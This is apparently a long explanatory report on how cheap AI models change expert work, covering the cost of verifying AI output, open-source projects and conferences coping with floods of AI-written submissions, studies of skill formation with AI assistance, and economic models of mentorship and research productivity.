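| Agent is cheaper | 4 tasks ("safe industrial zone") | 3 tasks ("runaway risk zone") |
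| Person is cheaper | 1 task ("human artisan zone") | 2 tasks ("pure tacit zone") |

Agents can do seven of the ten tasks cheaply, so "agent measurability" is 0.7. People can afford to check five, so "human measurability" is 0.5. The difference, 0.2, is the "measurability gap". Four tasks are in both groups, so the "verifiable share" is 0.4. The gap understates the danger here, because agents can do three tasks that people can't afford to check, while the gap of 0.2 suggests only two. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of the pressure on oversight.

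The paper predicts that growing computing power will push agent measurability towards 1, while human measurability will stay limited by experience, which people build slowly. It expects employers to use agents in the runaway risk zone anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the cost of failures. The paper calls the resulting waste and hidden risk a "Trojan Horse" externality.

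Hiring more experienced checkers lowers the cost of verification only if wages rise more slowly than experience. If a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect employers to ration experts, using them where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and leaving a lot of other work unchecked. Even where employers hire experts, they will have them check only samples. The best experts may gather in a few firms that can afford to insure the results.

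The paper gives structural engineering as one example of work in which clients pay for a guarantee. A non-specialist could produce a foundation design for a dollar but would still need a qualified engineer to take responsibility for it. Almost anyone could produce such work, but clients could rely on it only if someone from a small group of qualified people vouched for it, and the members of that group would probably earn more than before.

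### Will models take over the checking?

This prediction fails if models can check work as cheaply as they produce it. Catalini and colleagues answer this partly through their definitions. Once a machine can measure whether work passes a check, as with a software test, they count the check as ordinary execution instead of verification. Verification is then whatever checking people still have to do, so people's time necessarily limits it. How much checking that will be is an open question that the definitions can't settle.

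The paper's better argument is that models can share mistakes. When one model checks another's work, the measured cost of checking falls sharply and far more tasks appear to be verified. But if both models have the same blind spots, the checker approves the errors it most needs to catch.

In the finite element tests, agents' tests sometimes contained the same errors as their programs, and a separate testing model still approved a few incorrect programs. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which was tuned on older models' work, overrated newer models' work. An unchanged checker can therefore become less accurate as the work it checks becomes more convincing.

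Even a poor AI checker can save a person time. Suppose a 10-cent automatic check rejects half of all wrong attempts and passes every right one, and a person reviews each remaining attempt for $20. An accepted result from the 1.2-cent attempts then costs about $35 instead of $50, and one from the 96-cent attempts costs about $24 instead of $26. But as long as a person reviews the final version, even a perfect automatic check couldn't bring either figure below $20.

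*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes software projects that now use "software factories", in which one agent sorts incoming proposals, others reproduce the fault, write a fix and review it, and a person decides whether to accept it. Vercel, a web software company, built one for its AI SDK project, which had more than 1,000 open problem reports and almost 800 proposed changes by late June. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to make reviewing papers in theoretical computer science faster and better.

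The evidence supports a weaker version of the assumption. Models are already taking over much of the routine checking and will take over more. But they are much less reliable at catching errors that a similar model would make, and for now somebody still has to be responsible for the result. Checking will therefore get cheaper, but probably more slowly than producing the work.

### Where a computer can do the checking

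If the argument is right, outsiders should succeed first in work that a computer can check. Formal proof is the clearest case. Liam Price obtained a proof of Erdős problem 1196 that he couldn't verify himself, and Lean confirmed it. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original question, but that takes much less time than checking the proof.

Test suites do a similar job for software. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, runs 200 automated jobs on every proposed change, and nobody looks at a change until it has passed them all. Its creator says AI-written changes have therefore caused little trouble. The tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so a person still reviews the changes that pass.

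The most dramatic case comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. Players use the rebuilt code to move games to new machines, modify them or look for glitches. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the rebuilt code must compile into exactly the same instructions as the original game. Willison quotes a hobbyist who describes studying the game's machine instructions, working out what they do, and writing C code that reproduces them, including their order and the registers (small stores inside the processor) they use.

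A computer can make that comparison almost for free, so a failed attempt costs only the price of its tokens. At 1.2 cents per attempt, a model that succeeded once in every hundred attempts would produce a match for $1.20, and nobody would have to read the 99 failures. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* tested an automated process on 60 functions (self-contained pieces of a program) from two real projects, and the process matched 74% of them.

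On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked the progress of these projects, announced that it was closing. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reports the reasons given by its administrator, who uses the name Encounter. A moderately sized game had once taken several active contributors years. With models such as GPT-6 Astra, good guidance and human review, the work had become much faster, and Encounter could no longer tell which projects were led by people and which were done by AI. The site had shown each project's percentage of matched code to keep volunteers motivated, but some people were now using tokens only to raise that percentage.

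Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, explains that decomp.dev removed its public list and stopped taking new projects, but kept tracking existing ones on their own pages. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some other groups have given up altogether.

This is the strongest support so far for the claim that cheap models open up expert work to outsiders. Encounter, who dislikes the result, concedes that anyone with an AI subscription can now produce a version of a game that runs at a basic level. But the automatic check that let outsiders in covers only part of what the hobbyists valued, and the quarrels began over the rest. In the account that Willison quotes, good code should also look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written, which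 no compiler can test. Encounter complains of "hostile forks", in which people copy a project's unfinished code and have AI complete it, and of rushed, barely working versions of games that volunteers were still rebuilding.

### Conferences and funders

Research has no such test for whether a result is interesting, or whether its authors can explain it. The committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee expected more papers, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

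STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Other conferences had already grown quickly. SODA, another theory conference, had received 50% more papers than the year before, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000. For its 2027 meeting, STOC introduced five experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and all of them must be human.
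- Every submission is public.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, but must disclose how.

The video is the most interesting rule because it shifts some of the work of checking to the authors. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to present in person and be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Recording the video takes an afternoon for someone who understands the paper, but is very hard for someone who doesn't.

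The rules also don't require a degree or a university post, so they exclude fewer outsiders than they might appear to. Wouter van Doorn, who works through the proofs that models give him, could record such a video. Price probably couldn't, but only one author has to present, so he could submit a paper with a specialist.

The rules did not keep the number of papers down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, about twice the previous total and above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. If each paper needed three readers and the 99 committee members did all the reading, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 before. Outside reviewers will take some of that load. The list doesn't show how many of the extra papers came from newcomers, and established researchers who now work faster may have written most of them.

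Limits on submissions are crude because they treat a careful author's sixth paper the same as a careless author's. Funders have used them too. The US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after finding one who had submitted more than 40 in a single round. A model can write an application in minutes, but reviewing it takes several scientists' time.

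Further changes are likely. FOCS, another leading theory conference, discussed new review processes and formats at its November 2026 meeting, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions until January through the *FOCS community survey*.

### Open-source projects

Open-source maintainers have dealt with this problem for longer. Submitting a proposed change, known as a pull request, used to take enough effort to deter most people. The developer Frank Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls that effort a natural gate, and AI has removed it.

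Curl's experience with security reports shows how much work checking can take. From 2019, the project paid people who found real vulnerabilities, confirming 87 and paying out more than $100,000. According to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026), the share of genuine reports fell from more than 15% in the programme's early years to under 5% from 2025. Curl's creator blamed a surge of AI-written reports and ended the payments in January 2026. Chiang also describes how projects have closed such channels.

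The curl project pays to review security reports but not to produce them. By the formula, it used to need fewer than seven reviews to find a genuine report and now needs more than 20. At $20 a review, the cost of finding one real flaw rose from under $133 to over $400. The 200 automatic jobs that protect curl from bad code did not help, because someone who knows the code has to read each security report.

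Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes the same pressure on code review. Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, where some contributors have submitted more than ten pull requests in a day. Lamb's comments on a change often get what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes. Lamb used to put newcomers first because the project needed people who could write code. Now Lamb can get code from a model, and plans to concentrate on contributors who use the software.

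Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many of the newcomers want a record of accepted contributions to show to employers, rather than to help. Employers trusted such a record because it was hard to earn, so if Neil is right, that trust is partly responsible for the flood of contributions.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The number of these changes rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually closed them within three days and rarely accepted any, as expected for changes they had already marked as low-quality. Only 14% of contributors disclosed that they had used AI. Maintainers' reasons for rejection ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me", so some of the rejected work may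 have been sound.

Projects and the sites that host them responded with restrictions:

- GitHub has let projects switch off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators since February (GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026)).
- In June, it let projects cap how many pull requests a person can have open at once.
- In October, it also limited private security reports, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, reads as an admission that people can't keep up with them.
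- ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, ended its programme of paying contributors (Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*).

Outright bans on AI are less common. Chiang cites a website that tracks the policies of 221 large or widely used projects, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept them on conditions such as disclosure and human review.

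Some maintainers have had better experiences with AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a software library for building text terminals. The early AI fixes that de Icaza found in people's own copies of the code were wrong or superficial. Over the past year, most have come close to the right answer, and users who could once only report a fault can now send a repair. SwiftTerm is one library with a very experienced maintainer, and curl gets far more attention from strangers hoping for money, but de Icaza's account is good evidence that better models can reduce the work of reviewing by raising the success rate *p*.

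Restrictions screen the contributor instead of the contribution. This is quicker, but it favours people the project already knows and offers little protection against a determined attacker. Chiang points out that in two attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from developer accounts that projects already trusted.

It can also shut out the people that cheap models were supposed to bring in. Some projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, now refuse all outside code because the maintainers would rather have their own agents write it. Outsiders can still offer knowledge of the problem, such as a clear account of what goes wrong when a structural engineer loads a particular drawing. But since 29 June, GitHub has also let projects restrict problem reports to collaborators. This restriction worries Chiang most, because people who don't program take part mainly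 by reporting problems.

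## Do people still learn the skills the models supply?

Maintainers usually learn to judge a proposed fix by fixing faults themselves, and an engineer who can spot a bad calculation has probably done thousands of calculations. Models now do much of the work that provided this practice. If beginners who rely on models never develop the same judgement, fewer people will be able to use the models well once today's specialists retire.

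The BCG consultants who attempted data science with ChatGPT did no better on technical questions afterwards than those who hadn't used it. But they relied on ChatGPT's skills for only a few hours and had little reason to learn them. Trials of people learning something useful in their own occupation are a better test.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 developers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones.

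Half the developers had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution if asked. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible and to expect a quiz. The quiz had 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio, and nobody could use AI for it.

The developers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference in quiz scores was large. Anthropic gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, though the difference in the paper is 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The developers without AI had made more errors while programming and had to fix them unaided, which was probably good practice.

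Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted them by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
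| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So AI didn't prevent people from learning if they used it to understand the code. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who already found the material difficult may have been the ones who let it do the work. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

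Handing everything to the AI saved about five minutes over working without it. Doing so makes sense for a developer who will never use Trio again, but not for one who must maintain the programs or check code an agent writes with the library.

Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the trial was small, and the quiz came minutes after the work, so it doesn't measure what people would remember a month later. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people using them no longer have to think about what to ask at each step. This seems likely, but they didn't test it.

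Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also suggest that few people will choose to practise unaided. In the first, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter of the next group did so despite a stricter warning. They had to move to a platform where they could record people's screens.

### Other tests without the model

The same thing happens outside programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who asked may have been slower to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

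*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises several stronger experiments. In one, high school mathematics students who used an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on practice problems but 17% lower grades on an exam taken without AI. A version instructed to give hints also raised practice grades, but without the loss in the exam. Much of the difference therefore came from the model's instructions. A school can set those instructions for its pupils, but a junior engineer with a deadline can usually get the full answer by asking for it.

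In another experiment, practising patent lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. Some had apparently learned faster with AI, while others had relied on it instead of learning.

People can also lose skills they already have. After a group of trained specialists began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

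### Competitive programmers with and without AI

Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can practise programming problems and enter rated contests on the website, and nobody can effectively stop them using AI. Yao matched 2,480 of these users to the lists of contestants in two finals held in person without AI, those of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students.

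Yao could not observe AI use directly and inferred it from practice records. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among users who had not reached either final, each additional standard deviation of this pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 points. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship.

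The result reversed in the university finals. Among contestants who entered competitive programming after GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the pattern were in higher-scoring teams. However, this finding is based on only 80 results from 67 people and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better. Their records look alike until they take an exam without AI, such as the qualifying rounds for the finals. This explanation fits the lawyers and the Trio developers well, but the study is weak evidence that AI caused any of the patterns it found. Practice habits had begun to change before ChatGPT, and newer users differed most from older ones on hard problems, where AI would have helped least. Finalists were also more likely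 to drop out of the data, which may partly explain why they showed no loss.

If Yao is right, an employer can't tell from a portfolio which kind of beginner it is hiring. A short test without AI would be much more informative.

### Advanced work without the usual practice

System administrators traditionally learned by fixing small faults for years before designing systems. The 14 system administrators and other IT staff interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* now use AI for much of that routine work, and for work they were never trained to do. One, who said he was "not a programmer", builds bots in several programming languages he doesn't know.

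Several participants compared AI to having a teacher beside them, but some had noticed interns who seemed not to understand basic concepts. Another worried that people without a grounding in the subject could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. One participant said some projects that used to take two months now take two weeks. A manager who gets used to that pace will also leave beginners little time to puzzle things out.

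This is the impression of 14 people, and the researchers didn't test any interns. Experienced staff also complained about interns' grasp of the basics long before AI existed. The interviews are more useful for showing how the loss could happen. The participants now spend more of their time checking and correcting AI output, which takes skills they built by doing the work themselves. New staff may never do enough of that work to develop those skills.

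### Ide's model of how expertise passes on

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks what happens to a whole economy when machines take over beginners' tasks. Ide focuses on the tacit knowledge that people pick up by working alongside someone who has it. Some direct evidence that people learn this way comes from one large American company, where younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

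In the model, everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. An expert's project needs N units of routine work. Machines do I of them, and novices do the rest. A project produces

output = q × m^I × h^(N − I)

where q is the expert's skill, m is the productivity of machines and h is the lower productivity of novices. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill.

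Ide illustrates the model with N at 2.7 and I at 1, so each expert needs 1.7 novices. There are as many novices as experts, so only the best 59% of experts (1 ÷ 1.7) have novices, and the rest produce nothing. The next generation learns only from that 59%, so average skill rises.

Now suppose new machines can do another 0.5 units of the work. Each expert needs only 1.2 novices, so the best 83% of experts have some. No novice loses a job, but many now learn from worse experts. After t generations, output compared with an economy without the new machines is

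(m ÷ h)^Δ × s^(θ − 1) × s^(θt), where s = 1 − Δ ÷ (N − I)

Here Δ is the extra work the machines do, and θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. With m ÷ h at 2 and θ at 0.5, this comes to 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t. The 1.41 arises because machines do the work better than novices, and the 1.19 because the released novices allow more experts to produce. The 0.84 reflects the loss in each generation from learning with weaker mentors.

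| Generations after the new machines arrive | Output compared with no new machines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Output still grows, but by about 10% per generation instead of 30%. Ide's discount rate suggests periods of roughly ten years, so the gain would disappear in about 30 years. The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would change that date a great deal, but in the model the reversal always comes eventually.

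### Why firms might automate too much

In Ide's model, firms automate too much because novices can't pay for their training. A loss in the distant future doesn't by itself mean that firms are making a mistake.

Suppose a leading engineer would earn an extra $10,000 by replacing a graduate with a machine, and the graduate would earn $15,000 less over a career after training with someone less skilled. Both would be better off if the graduate paid the engineer $12,000 to keep the place. But graduates in the model have no savings, and a bank won't lend to them because it can't repossess what they learn. They can offer to work for less, but wages can't fall below zero, and the best experts already have more applicants than places for unpaid work. The engineer therefore buys the machine, and the two are $5,000 worse off in total than if the graduate had stayed.

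Real graduates rarely work for nothing, but junior bankers and lawyers accept very long hours for their pay so they can train at leading firms. A machine that does their work makes those hours less valuable, and the hours are all they have to offer.

Two developments could offset the loss. AI might save leading experts enough time that they run more projects. In Ide's example, they would need to run about 42% more to train as many novices as before (1.7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.42). Technology might also create new work for novices. Checking AI output could become such work if juniors do it alongside someone who knows what to look for. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the loss of junior work better than it fits larger teams.

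The model also assumes that machines do only routine work. If AI could supply judgement, or teach it as well as a good mentor does, weaker mentors would matter much less. Epoch AI's tests suggest that judgement was still a weakness of the best AI models in November 2026, but this is among the things most likely to change within Ide's 30 years.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less gloomy conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, people learn by doing tasks, and managers use AI both to automate existing tasks and to create new ones. When the capacity for learning is high, an economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI leads managers to create more tasks, so beginners learn more and later become better managers. In the other, cheaper AI mostly removes beginners' tasks, and learning can stop. Firms earn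 about the same profit in both, so they have little reason to prefer the better one.

The remedies differ between the two models. Loans for training would help in Ide's model, because a novice could then buy a place with a good mentor. They would do little in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, where no single worker or firm can change how much everybody learns. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing profits from automating tasks and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would discourage the creation of new tasks as well as automation.

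### Jobs and degrees for beginners

Employment data show some of the loss that Ide describes. The best-known study, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, uses payroll records. According to AEI (2025), an American think tank, it first found that since 2022 employment of early-career workers had grown 13% less in the jobs most exposed to AI than in other jobs. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown. Ide gives the study's later estimate as 16%. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, with no effect on senior staff.

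These are relative falls, so they don't mean that 16% of young workers lost their jobs. Some of the gap may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back at about the time ChatGPT came out. Firms that want to save money often stop hiring beginners first, which would also leave senior staff unaffected. Both studies' results held after controlling for several such trends, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

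Other researchers find less damage. Ide cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found young workers' employment and wages rose as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think its data were too coarse to detect the fall. In Brazil, AI appeared to displace young workers in administrative jobs but help those in production. In Denmark, many workers adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on earnings.

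None of these studies followed displaced beginners to their next jobs, so they don't test Ide's prediction that novices will end up with weaker mentors. News reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them are consistent with the prediction, but a weak job market would also push graduates toward those firms.

Undergraduate enrolment in computing in the United States fell in autumn 2026. Weak hiring of beginners may have put students off a degree that takes years, but the enrolment figures alone don't establish that. If it did, the students' decision could do as much harm as the automation itself, because smaller classes will produce fewer specialists even if firms start hiring beginners again by 2030.

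### The case that more people will learn

The fall in enrolment could also overstate the problem, because a degree is only one way to learn. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) saw promise in GitHub Copilot for helping people move into software careers, because less experienced developers gained more from it. Most of them worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot, but the argument is reasonable. Many beginners used to give up before they had made anything that worked. Someone who builds a useful tool on the first afternoon has a reason to keep going, and some of those people will want to know how it works.

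A model is also a patient, inexpensive teacher, which matters most to people who could never afford a human one. The hint-giving mathematics tutor shows that AI can help pupils practise without harming what they learn. In Anand and Idan's self-study experiment, students with ChatGPT scored higher in the final exam than students without it. When an AI assistant was out of service, call-centre workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before using it, so they had learned something from its suggestions.

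Chess has a longer record of people training with computers. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But a chess computer takes the place of the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves, whereas a coding agent writes the code for the user unless told not to.

Beginners also find it hard to direct their own learning. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers said AI helped them broaden their skills more quickly, but many worried about gaps in their knowledge. One complained that an assistant "only covers the range of questions I have in my mind". A course covers questions a beginner wouldn't think of. Anand and Idan found that a one-off list of topics in a sensible order helped novices learning with ChatGPT, so this problem may be easy to fix.

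Self-taught beginners find it harder to become specialists than to finish a first project, because they still need someone experienced, usually a colleague, to point out their mistakes. Open-source projects used to be the main alternative for people without a job in software, because maintainers reviewed newcomers' code for free. More people can now start on their own, but some maintainers get their code from models and have closed their projects to outsiders, so fewer people find someone to learn from.

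## How does cheap expert output change the economics of research and development?

An economy that trains fewer specialists could still do more research if models took on enough of the work. How much more depends on how easily extra effort turns into new ideas, and on what researchers need besides expert time.

### Effort and ideas

Economists describe this with an idea production function. A common version is:

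growth in ideas = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Growth is the yearly percentage increase in A, the stock of useful ideas. E is research effort, and c is a constant. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β captures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Researchers can build on old ideas, but they have usually found the easiest ones already. With constant effort, ideas grow at a constant rate if β is zero and more and more slowly if it is above zero.

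The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found strong evidence for the second case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth continued because companies and governments kept paying for more research.

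Cheap models add to research effort, E. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, a tenfold increase in effort would make up for about 43 years of decline, provided the economy used it only to keep growing at the old rate. The economy could instead grow faster temporarily. With λ and β both at 1, ten times the effort makes ideas grow ten times as fast at first. Growth then slows, returning to the old rate as the stock of ideas approaches ten times what it would otherwise have been. Growth stays higher only if effort also keeps rising faster, which could happen if the models keep improving.

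Models also make the existing stock easier to use, as when they found answers to Erdős problems in old papers.

### When experiments become most of the bill

Research also includes experiments, and cheap models don't lower the price of materials such as concrete. Suppose a project to improve machine foundations costs $100,000. Of that, $60,000 goes to desk work, such as reading, calculating, programming and writing up, and $40,000 goes to building and shaking test foundations.

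If AI makes the desk work ten times cheaper, its cost falls from $60,000 to $6,000 and the project's total cost falls from $100,000 to $46,000. A fixed budget then pays for about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if the desk work were free, the tests would still cost $40,000, so the budget could pay for at most 2.5 times as many. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much a program can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

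The result depends heavily on how much of the work happens at a desk:

| Desk work as a share of cost | New cost when desk work is ten times cheaper | Projects for the same budget | Limit if desk work is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The share of a project's cost that falls is close to 100% in pure mathematics. It is far lower in a drug trial, because patients still have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results. The cost of having people check the work doesn't fall either. If that checking is half the desk work in the foundation project, the project costs $73,000, and the budget pays for only 1.4 times as many projects.

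More projects don't mean proportionally more discoveries. A sensible firm was already funding its best ideas, so the ones it adds will probably be worse.

The limit of 2.5 holds only if every project needs the same tests. Suppose the engineers could halve the tests by doing three times as much desk work, simulating hundreds of foundations and building only the most informative ones. At the old prices, this would cost $180,000 for desk work and $20,000 for tests, or $200,000 in total, so nobody would do it. With desk work ten times cheaper, it costs $18,000 + $20,000 = $38,000, and the budget pays for 2.6 times as many projects, just over the old limit. If desk work became 100 times cheaper, the budget would pay for 4.6 times as many.

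Economists often assume that researchers can keep making this trade, using a Cobb-Douglas function:

research = D^0.6 × T^0.4

D is desk work and T is tests. A firm that still spends 60% of its budget on desk work gets ten times as much of it and the same number of tests, so it does 10^0.6, or about four, times as much research. In this version, the amount of research has no upper limit. Each project uses about a quarter of the tests it used before.

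That is too optimistic at the extremes, since it implies that enough desk work could replace almost every test. A simulation of a foundation can only be as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the soil, and choosing which tests to skip takes research judgement, which models still lack. For the foundation project, the true figure is probably between 2.2 and four times.

### Genius on demand

Models might also supply the scarcest kind of research labour, the ability to answer questions that nobody has answered before. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) analyses how an organisation would use an unlimited supply of this labour.

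In the model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer in the middle is known. The further a question is from the middle, the less useful the known answer is for answering it. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, as a software developer does when applying a standard algorithm to a familiar problem. At a distance d from the middle, their answer is worth 1 − d ÷ q, so beyond the distance q they are better off not answering. Geniuses can find the exact answer to any question, but this takes more effort the further the question is from the middle, so their answer is worth 1 − η × d². The higher η is, the faster the effort grows with distance. AI geniuses work the same way, but their η is at least as high as that of human geniuses.

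The table shows these values for one example, with q at 0.25, η at 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI, human geniuses are scarce, so a manager assigns them to the questions where they add the most. These are at a distance of 0.25, just beyond the reach of routine workers, where a genius adds 0.88. A genius adds only 0.38 at 0.1, because a routine worker would have given a decent answer anyway, and 0.50 at 0.5, because the work is so hard. Many of the most distant questions therefore get no answer.

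In the short run after AI arrives, the manager leaves the routine workers where they are. AI geniuses handle questions that nobody was answering and the easier questions that human geniuses used to answer. The human geniuses concentrate on the most distant of their old questions, where their lead over AI is largest.

In the long run, the manager reassigns everybody. Human geniuses take the most distant questions, AI takes the rest, and routine workers have nothing left to do. This happens whenever AI's η is at most 1 ÷ q², which is 16 in this example, so AI could be eight times as inefficient as human geniuses and still displace every routine worker. If its η were 20, routine workers would keep only the questions between 0.2 and 0.25, the hardest they can answer, because AI would still do better on the easier ones.

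The prediction is bleak for most people in research and development, since much of their work applies known methods. But it rests on several strong assumptions. In the model, AI geniuses never give a wrong answer, an organisation can have as many of them as it likes, and answers are not kept after use. In reality, each new answer becomes another known point, which would give routine workers new questions within their reach.

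The assumption that AI does worst on the most distant questions, which favours humans, also looks doubtful, at least in mathematics, since Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If AI's η fell below the human one, human geniuses would have no advantage at any distance. Agrawal and colleagues think the greatest value may come from people and AI working together, which their model leaves out. In a later essay on the rising returns to experimentation, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), Agrawal and Gans expect society to adapt too slowly to a "genius supply shock".

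### Garicano's reply

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano argues that the outcome depends on what is scarce once AI is plentiful. He starts from Ide and Talamàs' model, in which people and AI with different amounts of knowledge solve problems, and compares the supply of computing power with the supply of problems that AI can attempt.

If there are more problems than AI can get through, computing power is valuable, and people earn money by saving it or by solving problems AI can't. If there is more computing power than problems, and AI works by itself, computing power costs almost nothing. Everybody who knows less than the AI loses their job, and much of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. But if every problem still needs a person, perhaps because somebody has to be responsible for the result, nobody becomes unemployed. The income goes to workers,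 and their wages become more equal.

Garicano's example of the last case is radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model was beating them on some benchmarks. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. Hospitals still need a person involved because medical images vary too much and liability is too great a concern.

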